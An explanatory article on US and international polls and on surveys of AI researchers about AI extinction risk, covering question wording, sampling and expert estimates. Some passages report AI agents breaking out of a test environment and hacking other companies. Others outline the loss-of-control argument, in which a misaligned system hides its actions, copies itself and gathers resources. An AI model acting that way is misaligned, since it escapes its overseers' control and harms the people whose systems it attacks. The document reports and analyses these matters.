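# Public opinion and expert disagreement about the risks of artificial intelligence, and the credibility of popular books on the topic

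## What is being asked, and of whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require a human mind, such as writing, translating, programming or recognising a face. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, pollsters have asked the public about the possible harms of AI, survey teams have asked researchers, and authors and journalists have written about them for general readers. Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI. AI researchers disagree widely, but they typically estimate a low, though not negligible, chance of catastrophe. Many readers learn about the subject from trade books, which publishers sell to the general public, usually without peer review. One of these is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

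Some of the disagreement is real, but some of it comes from people answering different questions. "AI risk" can mean anything from a faked voice on a phone call to human extinction.

### Risks under one name

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems such as ChatGPT that can do many different tasks) into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Polls and surveys are easier to interpret with a rougher division into harms that people already suffer, deliberate large-scale misuse, and loss of control.

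Fraud, bias and job loss are the usual examples of present harm. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent, though Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common this is. A hiring program can be biased if it learns from a firm's past decisions and gives lower scores to the kind of applicant the firm used to reject. The early evidence Bengio and colleagues reviewed showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists still disagree about how AI will affect employment in the future.

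Misuse includes fraud, but writers on catastrophe usually mean weapons and attacks on infrastructure, where a person intends the harm and the AI supplies skill that the person lacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

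Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The argument usually starts from a failure of alignment, the work of getting a system to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. If a system pursues a slightly different goal, people could keep it from reaching that goal by correcting it or switching it off, so a capable enough system has a reason to hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere and gather resources. Whether this ends in an expensive clean-up or in human extinction depends on how capable the system is and how much people have handed over to it. The worst cases are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Misuse can also lead to these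 outcomes, for instance through an engineered pandemic.

The evidence is much better for some of these risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI-generated media and on cybersecurity as robust, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Survey respondents can therefore draw partly on experience when asked about fraud, but when asked about extinction they have to make a judgement about machines that nobody has built yet.

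### The public debate since 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The center said in a preamble, which DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might open up discussion. The statement gives no probability or date, so people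 who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 50% could both sign it. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) nevertheless placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is more than the signatories had agreed to. The same day, the Los Angeles Times asked in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

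The argument intensified again in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment broke out and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade".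 He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Both men also said that today's models pose no threat of extinction. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* included this qualification, but most headlines omitted it.

### "Concerned about", "likely" and "10% probable"

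People's concern about an event depends on both how bad it would be and how likely they think it is. A homeowner who buys fire insurance is concerned about fire even if she doesn't expect her house to burn down. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a hundred can truthfully tell a pollster that he is very concerned, and so can someone who has never thought about how likely it is.

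"Likely" refers only to probability, and in ordinary speech it means more likely than not. Suppose Hubinger's "greater than 10%" stands for 15%. If a pollster asked him whether AI was likely to kill everyone within ten years, he would have to answer no, and one of the more alarmed people in the industry would be counted with those who think the idea absurd. Vaguer phrases leave even more room for interpretation. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a long-standing researcher on AI safety, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take that to mean 2% and another 40%.

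If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, about ten of those days should be wet, and anybody can count them. An estimate of the chance of extinction can't be checked this way. Hinton, who recently put that chance at between 10% and 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are offering a "gut feeling", as the Axios journalist Scribner (2026) recounts in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. That is a reason to treat the numbers as rough statements of belief, more informative than the word "concerned" but much less informative than a weather forecast.

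An estimate must also specify an event and a time span. People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but Scribner points out that some speakers mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. That range may concern a different event from Hubinger's figure for the death of all humans, even if the numbers look similar.

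The deadline in the question matters just as much. If the chance of extinction were 10% in every decade, the chance of surviving seven decades would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%, which leaves a 52% chance of extinction. Two people who agreed completely about the danger could therefore answer 10% and 52% if one was asked about the next decade and the other about the next seven. Journalists easily lose such details. Hubinger gave an estimate for "the next decade", and the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported this correctly, but the summary above it said "this decade", which brought the deadline forward from 2036 to about 2030.

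### The people called experts

Survey teams and journalists apply the word "expert" to at least four groups, and a person can belong to several of them.

Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences are the easiest group to survey, because the author lists are public and a survey team can write to everyone on them. Machine learning is the method behind modern AI, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers publish largely at annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. They know how current systems work, but most of them work on narrower technical problems, and knowing how to make a model translate better does not by itself teach someone how societies break down.

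Laboratory staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic see unreleased models and internal tests that outsiders do not. Nobody outside has a full list of these staff, so the public mostly hears from those who choose to speak, through resignations, open letters and posts. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, spoke out this way to back Coxon in a personal capacity, as LBC reported in *'They're gambling with our lives'*. The 1,300 signatures on the July letter show that many employees agreed with it, but not what share did, because nobody counted those who read it and declined to sign.

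Staff also have money at stake, and it is not obvious which way that pushes them. The Los Angeles Times reported that cynics suspect big companies of stressing the danger to attract regulation that keeps competitors out. Coxon's case fits this poorly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his shares. That is evidence of his sincerity, but it has no bearing on whether he is right or on his former employers' motives.

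AI-safety specialists work at companies, universities and non-profit organisations to prevent these harms. They have usually spent the most time with the arguments about loss of control. But people who already think the danger is great are more likely to choose this career, so a high average estimate of the risk among specialists may reflect who enters the field as well as what they learn there. The average among engineers who make AI more powerful may be low for a similar reason, since a person who expected disaster might well have chosen other work.

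Forecasters may have no technical background. Researchers who run forecasting tournaments score participants on questions such as who will win an election or whether a war will spread, and call those with unusually accurate records superforecasters. Such a record is evidence of skill, but it mostly covers questions that resolve within months or a few years, and no one has a record on human extinction.

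### Samples, response rates and averages

A pollster cannot question a whole country and must choose whom to ask. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being invited. The pollster might, for example, draw home addresses at random. Because the selection is random, statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the true figure by chance alone. With 1,000 respondents and an even split of opinion, the difference will be within about three percentage points nineteen times out of twenty.

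An opt-in panel is cheaper. It is a pool of volunteers who often joined through a website in return for small payments. The pollster draws respondents from this pool and weights their answers to match the population. If women over 65 are half as common among the respondents as in the country, each of their answers counts double. Weighting corrects only for the traits that the pollster measured. People who answer online questionnaires for money may use chatbots more than other people of the same age and education, and weighting by age and education will not remove that difference.

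A team surveying conference authors can invite everyone on the list, so the choice of whom to invite introduces no error, but most busy people ignore such invitations. A low response rate (the share of those invited who answer) makes the results less accurate when people who answer hold different views from those who don't. This error is called non-response bias. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction. If 30% of the worried researchers answer and 10% of the rest do, the team receives 60 worried replies and 80 others. The response rate is 14%, and 43% of respondents are worried, more than double the true 20%. If both groups had answered at a rate of 14%, the survey result would have been about right. The response rate alone therefore doesn't show the size or direction of the error, so a careful team looks for other evidence, such as whether early and late responders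 differ.

Someone has to reduce a survey's answers to a single figure. If nine researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 95%, the median (the middle answer when they are ranked) is 5%. The mean (the sum divided by nine) is 16%, mostly because one person said 95%. Estimates of AI catastrophe tend to be lopsided in this way, with many low answers and a few very high ones. A journalist can honestly report either figure, but the two leave quite different impressions. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, but it would stay at 5% even if the three highest answers all rose to 99%.

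### Trade books, papers and official reviews

Readers who want the reasoning behind such numbers have to turn to longer texts, which vary widely in how they are checked. The publisher of a trade book judges whether it will sell. An editor works on structure and clarity, and a lawyer may check for libel, but the author is generally responsible for the facts and may or may not hire a fact-checker. The author does not have to present the other side. A trade book can still be right, and its notes may cite excellent research, but readers can infer little from publication alone about its evidential basis, meaning the observations, experiments, data and arguments that support its claims.

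In peer review, a few specialists, often anonymous, read a paper's methods and can demand changes, and an editor or conference committee can reject the paper. Reviewers seldom repeat the experiments, so their approval means the work looked sound to competent readers. Many AI papers circulate as preprints, which researchers post online before review or without it, and newspapers often report on them at that stage.

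An official evidence review weighs what others have found rather than trying to make a new discovery. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. More than 30 people write it, with Bengio as chair. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A later draft goes to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior academic advisers, and to representatives of civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The writers have full discretion over the text, including which comments to adopt, so no government or company can veto a passage, and no outside editor can reject the whole report as a journal could. They make no specific policy recommendations.

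Such a process makes it harder for one person's opinion to pass as the state of knowledge, but the people involved are not neutral. Bengio and Hinton, a senior adviser, both signed the 2023 extinction statement, while another adviser, Arvind Narayanan, co-wrote the sceptical trade book *AI Snake Oil*. The process is also slow, and the February 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

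## Opinion polls of the public

In the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several pollsters asked Americans about the dangers of AI, and most respondents said they were worried. The size of that majority and the specific worries depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Far fewer people call extinction likely, and very few rank AI among their top issues as voters.

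### The polls of autumn 2026

Public First, a London firm working for Politico, surveyed 2,064 US adults online on September 13–15 about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These total 63%, which the article rounds up to "about two-thirds". Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). That headline greatly overstates the result, because the majority includes people who called the risk only moderate. Without them, the share is 37%.

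YouGov, an online polling company, interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News on September 16–18. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though there was also optimism about scientific advances. The public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The largest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30. In it, 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Some of the 73% may therefore be thinking mainly of a terrorist or a hostile government using AI,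 which is a different fear from Coxon's.

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on an October poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

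### Testing the headline "most Americans fear extinction"

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). An editor could put that headline on almost any of these polls, but the 27% figure doesn't measure whether those voters care.

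| Wording | Source | Result | Support for the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned, 38% very | Good, if "fear" includes mild concern about a possibility |
| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll, September 2026 | 63% moderate or higher, 37% significant or almost certain | Partial, since "moderate" has no agreed size |
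| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% | None, if "fear" means "expect" |
| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times, on the AP-NORC poll, October 2026 | 64% | None, since people have many reasons to want a slower pace |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 53% | None, since the question concerns daily life |

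The last two rows are the easiest to misuse, because both show a worried majority. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his first concern about AI was losing his job to a self-driving truck. A schoolteacher in Utah, also interviewed, worried most about the effects on children. People with such worries can reasonably call the pace too fast without thinking about extinction.

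Small changes in wording go with large differences in results, even among questions that mention human survival. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said very or somewhat. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023) reports that a month later Ipsos asked 4,415 adults for Reuters about a threat to the future of civilisation, and 61% said that AI could pose one. Opinion is unlikely to have moved fifteen points in a month. It is easier to agree that something "could threaten" civilisation than to be concerned that it "will cause the end" of the species, because a threat may never be realised and civilisation can fall while people survive. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is weaker still, so the difference between its 73% and YouGov's 46% probably comes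 partly from the question and partly from three years of news.

Poll results on whether AI is "likely" to destroy humanity are no more consistent. The Argument's figure was 27%, but Android Central summarised an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll under the headline *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, which gives no timeframe. In a separate 2023 YouGov survey about nine possible causes of extinction, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

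The other answers in that survey show how loosely people use the phrase. Nuclear weapons came first, with 70% of respondents calling them at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. An act of God got 62% and an alien invasion 25%. Since 70% and 62% add up to 132%, at least 32% of respondents must have given that answer for both nuclear weapons and an act of God. Humanity can be wiped out only once, so these respondents can't have meant that each was more likely than not. They seem to have meant something closer to "I can imagine it", and the 44% who gave that answer for AI may have meant the same.

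AI ranks lower when respondents have to choose between dangers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens on August 14–16 of that year to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% picked robots or AI, against 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. Because of the limit of three, the question measures rank, so someone who gave AI a 5% chance of ending humanity would leave it out if three other causes seemed more likely. The limit also makes comparisons between parties unreliable. Republicans chose AI slightly more often than Democrats (18% against 12%), but 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left those Democrats fewer choices for AI.

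### How high AI ranks among people's priorities

The Argument also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. According to Jain, a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did name AI. So fewer than one in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue.

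Jain's headline attributes this to voters not caring, but his own explanation is more careful. He says the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their lives. Other explanations also fit the numbers. A voter may think that no politician can do anything about AI, or that extinction is a century away and her rent is more urgent. Some may have called extinction likely without much conviction. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, but all of them suggest that few of the 27% organise their politics around the danger.

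The Argument's poll preceded the summer's hacks and September's warnings, which might have raised AI's rank. But *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published by the polling company Gallup, found that the leading priorities in late October were still the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Some AI-related issues had entered the campaign by then. The Associated Press noted that data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, were prominent in several major races. Voters can oppose data centres because they raise electricity bills and change neighbourhoods, without holding any view on superintelligence.

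### Change since 2023, and the split between left and right

In November 2023, YouGov repeated its April question about the end of the human race with 1,989 adults, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned, down three points. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that the figure was 36% in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used almost identical wording. Chatbots spread and improved quickly over those twenty months, but concern about extinction stayed about the same or fell.

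Concern about AI ending humanity has since risen, mostly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The three-point gap in 2023 could be due to sampling error, but the seventeen-point gap in 2026 is too large for that.

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows a similar pattern on a milder question, whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was again 52% in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, opposite changes in the two parties cancelled out, as concern rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Most of the change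 was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties hardly changed.

In the two series, general unease about AI and fear of extinction both grew by nearly twenty points on the left. On the right, general unease fell, but fear of extinction did not change. Pew's June survey also shows that Democrats had already overtaken Republicans in concern before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the events of the summer can't have started the split. A plausible cause is that people take their lead from politicians they trust, and President Trump has promoted AI and dismissed warnings about extinction. Neither series tests that explanation, and Democrats may have their own reasons, such as jobs. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce employment rose from 58% in 2024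 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share barely changed.

Polls from the autumn of 2026 mostly found Democrats more worried about AI than Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

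Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, however, describes a survey that found more concern on the right. The survey, conducted between February 28 and March 2, 2026, covered 1,004 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Of these, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The share was higher among Republicans (58%) and highest among very conservative voters (63%). The question was about control, which conservatives may associate with surveillance or powerful institutions as much as with machines. Most respondents also spoke to a live interviewer, whereas YouGov's panelists fill in a form online. It is hard to say which difference matters. The finding that people on the left worry more is well supported for AI in general, but less so for the fear of losing control.

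Harris and Trump voters also held fairly similar views. In Politico's poll, 70% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of each group called the destruction of humanity almost certain. The main difference was in the next answer, with 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters seeing a significant risk.

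Other measures rose earlier and then levelled off. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year before. Six months later, after the hacks and the resignations, the figure was 53%. The summer's news about machines escaping human control apparently did little to change what people expected from AI in their own lives.

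### Trust in the companies and their warnings

Polls show little public trust in AI companies and their leaders. Only 3% of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders, while 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none. The companies themselves fared somewhat better in a Pew survey, where 59% of respondents had little or no confidence that they would develop AI responsibly, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. When YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May 2026 why these companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought they wanted to advance science and medicine, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

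In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make the products look powerful. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents trusted these leaders even somewhat. If both polls are accurate, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust AI leaders but think their warnings are sincere. These views are compatible, since an executive can fear his product and still sell it.

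In Pew's study, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, and about four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on the issue. Independent safety standards are much more popular. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of requiring companies to meet them, even if this slowed development. A larger share, 91%, thought it important for the country to establish "guardrails", but this is weaker evidence of support because the question did not mention a drawback such as slower development.

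### Polls outside the United States

Public First's September polling for Politico covered 12,407 adults in six countries. The share who wanted to pause AI development was almost certainly 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian article based on a report by the news agency TASS, presents these figures as the shares who see a risk that AI will destroy humanity. But in the same poll 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, while 48% wanted a pause. If so, opinion on a pause was similar in these five countries, with less than six points between the highest and the lowest. Spain was the exception, and the article reports that 39.8% there preferred to continue development.

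Worry about AI also rose in Britain. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, during the same run of warnings that preceded the American polls. Polls taken just after frightening news cannot show how much of the worry will last, and finding out whether the warnings caused it takes an experiment.

### Answers that depend on the options

Pollsters also influence results through the answers they offer. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI because it was already "good enough" and continuing to develop it for its benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue evidently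 want something in between. Campaigners could therefore cite these polls for opposite conclusions about whether the country favours a halt.

AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports a May 2025 Harris Poll for Axios in which 77% of 2,123 adults wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". The headline mentions only speed, but the option also included getting it right, which few people would oppose. In December 2025, Fox News offered voters a more balanced choice between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, so the preference held even when the question included a reason to move fast, though the word "careful" also makes that option sound better.

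Poll results are more consistent when the question is simply about the speed of AI development. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 63% said too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. Eight months later AP-NORC, which did not offer a "not sure" option, found 64%, 27% and 8%. The share saying "too quickly" was therefore about the same with or without that option, and the undecided seem to come almost entirely from people who would otherwise call the pace about right or too slow. In YouGov's online panel (YouGov, 2026), majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans called the pace too quick at the end of May, and a similar question three weeks earlier had produced 71% overall. These pollsters used different methods and all found between 63% and 71%, so a reader can trust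 that most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly.

Organisations that pay for polls usually help shape the questions. Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, had the Bullfinch Group survey 2,000 adults online on September 6–11, 2025. The first question in Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) is whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, with weapons of mass destruction and the blackmail of users given as examples. Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The examples introduced these dangers to respondents who had not thought of them, and yes is the correct answer for nearly anything that people could use. The result is probably an accurate record of how people answer that question, but it is weak evidence of what they would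 have raised themselves. To its credit, Demand Progress published the wording.

Independent polls have a related problem, because an earlier question can suggest an idea to respondents. YouGov's August 2025 report includes a note that 66 questions from the same survey were left out, so readers cannot tell what respondents had just been thinking about when they chose the most likely causes of extinction.

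### How firm the opinions are

Many respondents admit they don't know the subject well. In that same survey, 14% said they understood AI issues a great deal and 41% a fair amount, while 40% said not very much or not at all. Fear of extinction was more common among people who said they knew a great deal about AI or used it often. In the survey of late 2024, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, against 36% overall. In YouGov's 2023 survey, the figure was 63% among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often and 37% among those who never did.

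General pessimism about AI, however, is less common among heavy users. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey of a panel of adults recruited as a probability sample. Of those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its effect on the country over ten years to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. These are different surveys from different years, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, regular use may make people both more appreciative of what AI does now and more willing to believe that it could become dangerous.

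The Annenberg Center interviewed 1,241 people in the spring and again in the summer, which makes it possible to measure how consistent their answers were. The correlation between the two sets of answers would be 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the spring answers did not help predict the summer ones. For the expected effect of AI on the country, it was 0.64, which means the spring answers account for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in the summer ones. The correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.66, for how often people had used AI in the past month, a question about behaviour rather than belief. Some of the instability therefore reflects people misremembering, ticking a neighbouring box or experiencing real changes in their lives, rather than holding weak opinions.

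The noise largely cancels out in the totals. The share expecting a negative effect was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference well within the margin of error. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in those four months. Opinion can therefore move quickly once an issue becomes concrete, and Jain suspects it will do so with the larger dangers of AI. The Annenberg Center did not ask about extinction, and most people have had even less occasion to form a settled view on that.

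### Milder answers about one's own life

People worry less about AI's effects on themselves than on society. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 40% of Americans saw generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) as very or extremely risky for society, 32% for the average American and 23% for themselves. Similarly, in YouGov's August 2025 survey, 62% thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of employed people were very or fairly worried about their own jobs. Seven months later, TechSpot reported, Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed people were concerned about AI making their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

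The two kinds of answer are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, it would be a national crisis, but nine workers in ten would still be right to think that their own job was safe. The gap may also exist because people judge society from the news and their own situation from experience, and the news is more alarming. Personal experience doesn't help people judge the risk of extinction, and they can't reasonably expect to survive if everyone else in the country dies. When they answer questions about it, they have little to go on except what they have read, heard or seen in films such as *The Terminator*, which Theusch, the truck driver, brought up.

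### What the margin of error leaves out

Published margins of error make online polls look more exact than they are. YouGov drew its 1,128 respondents in August 2025 from an opt-in panel and weighted them by age, race, education, past vote and several other traits. The weights ranged from 0.052 to 5.115, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted almost a hundred times as much as the least. Uneven weights widen the margin of error, from about 2.9 points for a simple random sample of 1,128 people to the 3.8 that YouGov reports, which is about what a random sample of 650 would give. The reported margin doesn't include any bias from who joins an opt-in panel.

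Using volunteers instead of a random sample is probably a minor problem for the questions in this section. Both kinds of poll agree closely on whether AI is moving too fast, but two polls of similar quality can differ by thirty points or more on extinction if one asks whether people are "concerned" about it and the other asks whether they think it is "likely".

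## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for a probability, which avoids vague words like "concerned" and "likely". The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace. In its latest round, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and the mean was 18%. But only about one in ten invited researchers replied. Teams that surveyed other experts or worded their questions differently have found medians from 2% to 25%.

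### Whom AI Impacts asks

For its surveys, AI Impacts emails everyone who published at certain leading venues in the previous year and whose address it can find, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and in 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal.

The 2023 round was the largest. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the total. It first ran a pilot that offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003, then compared the response rates and offered everyone $50. About 1,600 emails bounced, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, 15% of those with working addresses.

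AI Impacts fielded the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the last figure. It also calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

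| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | not asked directly | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

"High-level machine intelligence" is AI Impacts' term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

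The survey measures respondents' views on catastrophe in two ways. In one question, respondents suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists and divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the other, respondents directly estimate the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table's figures come from this second question.

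### The jump from 5% to 10%

Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, the mean answer to the direct question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. AI Impacts also asked two variants of the question. Across all three versions (1,489 answers), the mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

A small change of opinion could have doubled the median in fourteen months, because people tend to answer in round numbers and few would choose 7% or 8%. The median therefore stays at 5% until half of the respondents say 10% or more, and then it jumps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports shares for the 2023 round which imply that about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% across the three versions. In 2024, 51% did. The median would have doubled if four or five researchers in every hundred had moved from 5% to 10%. The mean for the general version rose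 by only about two points, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

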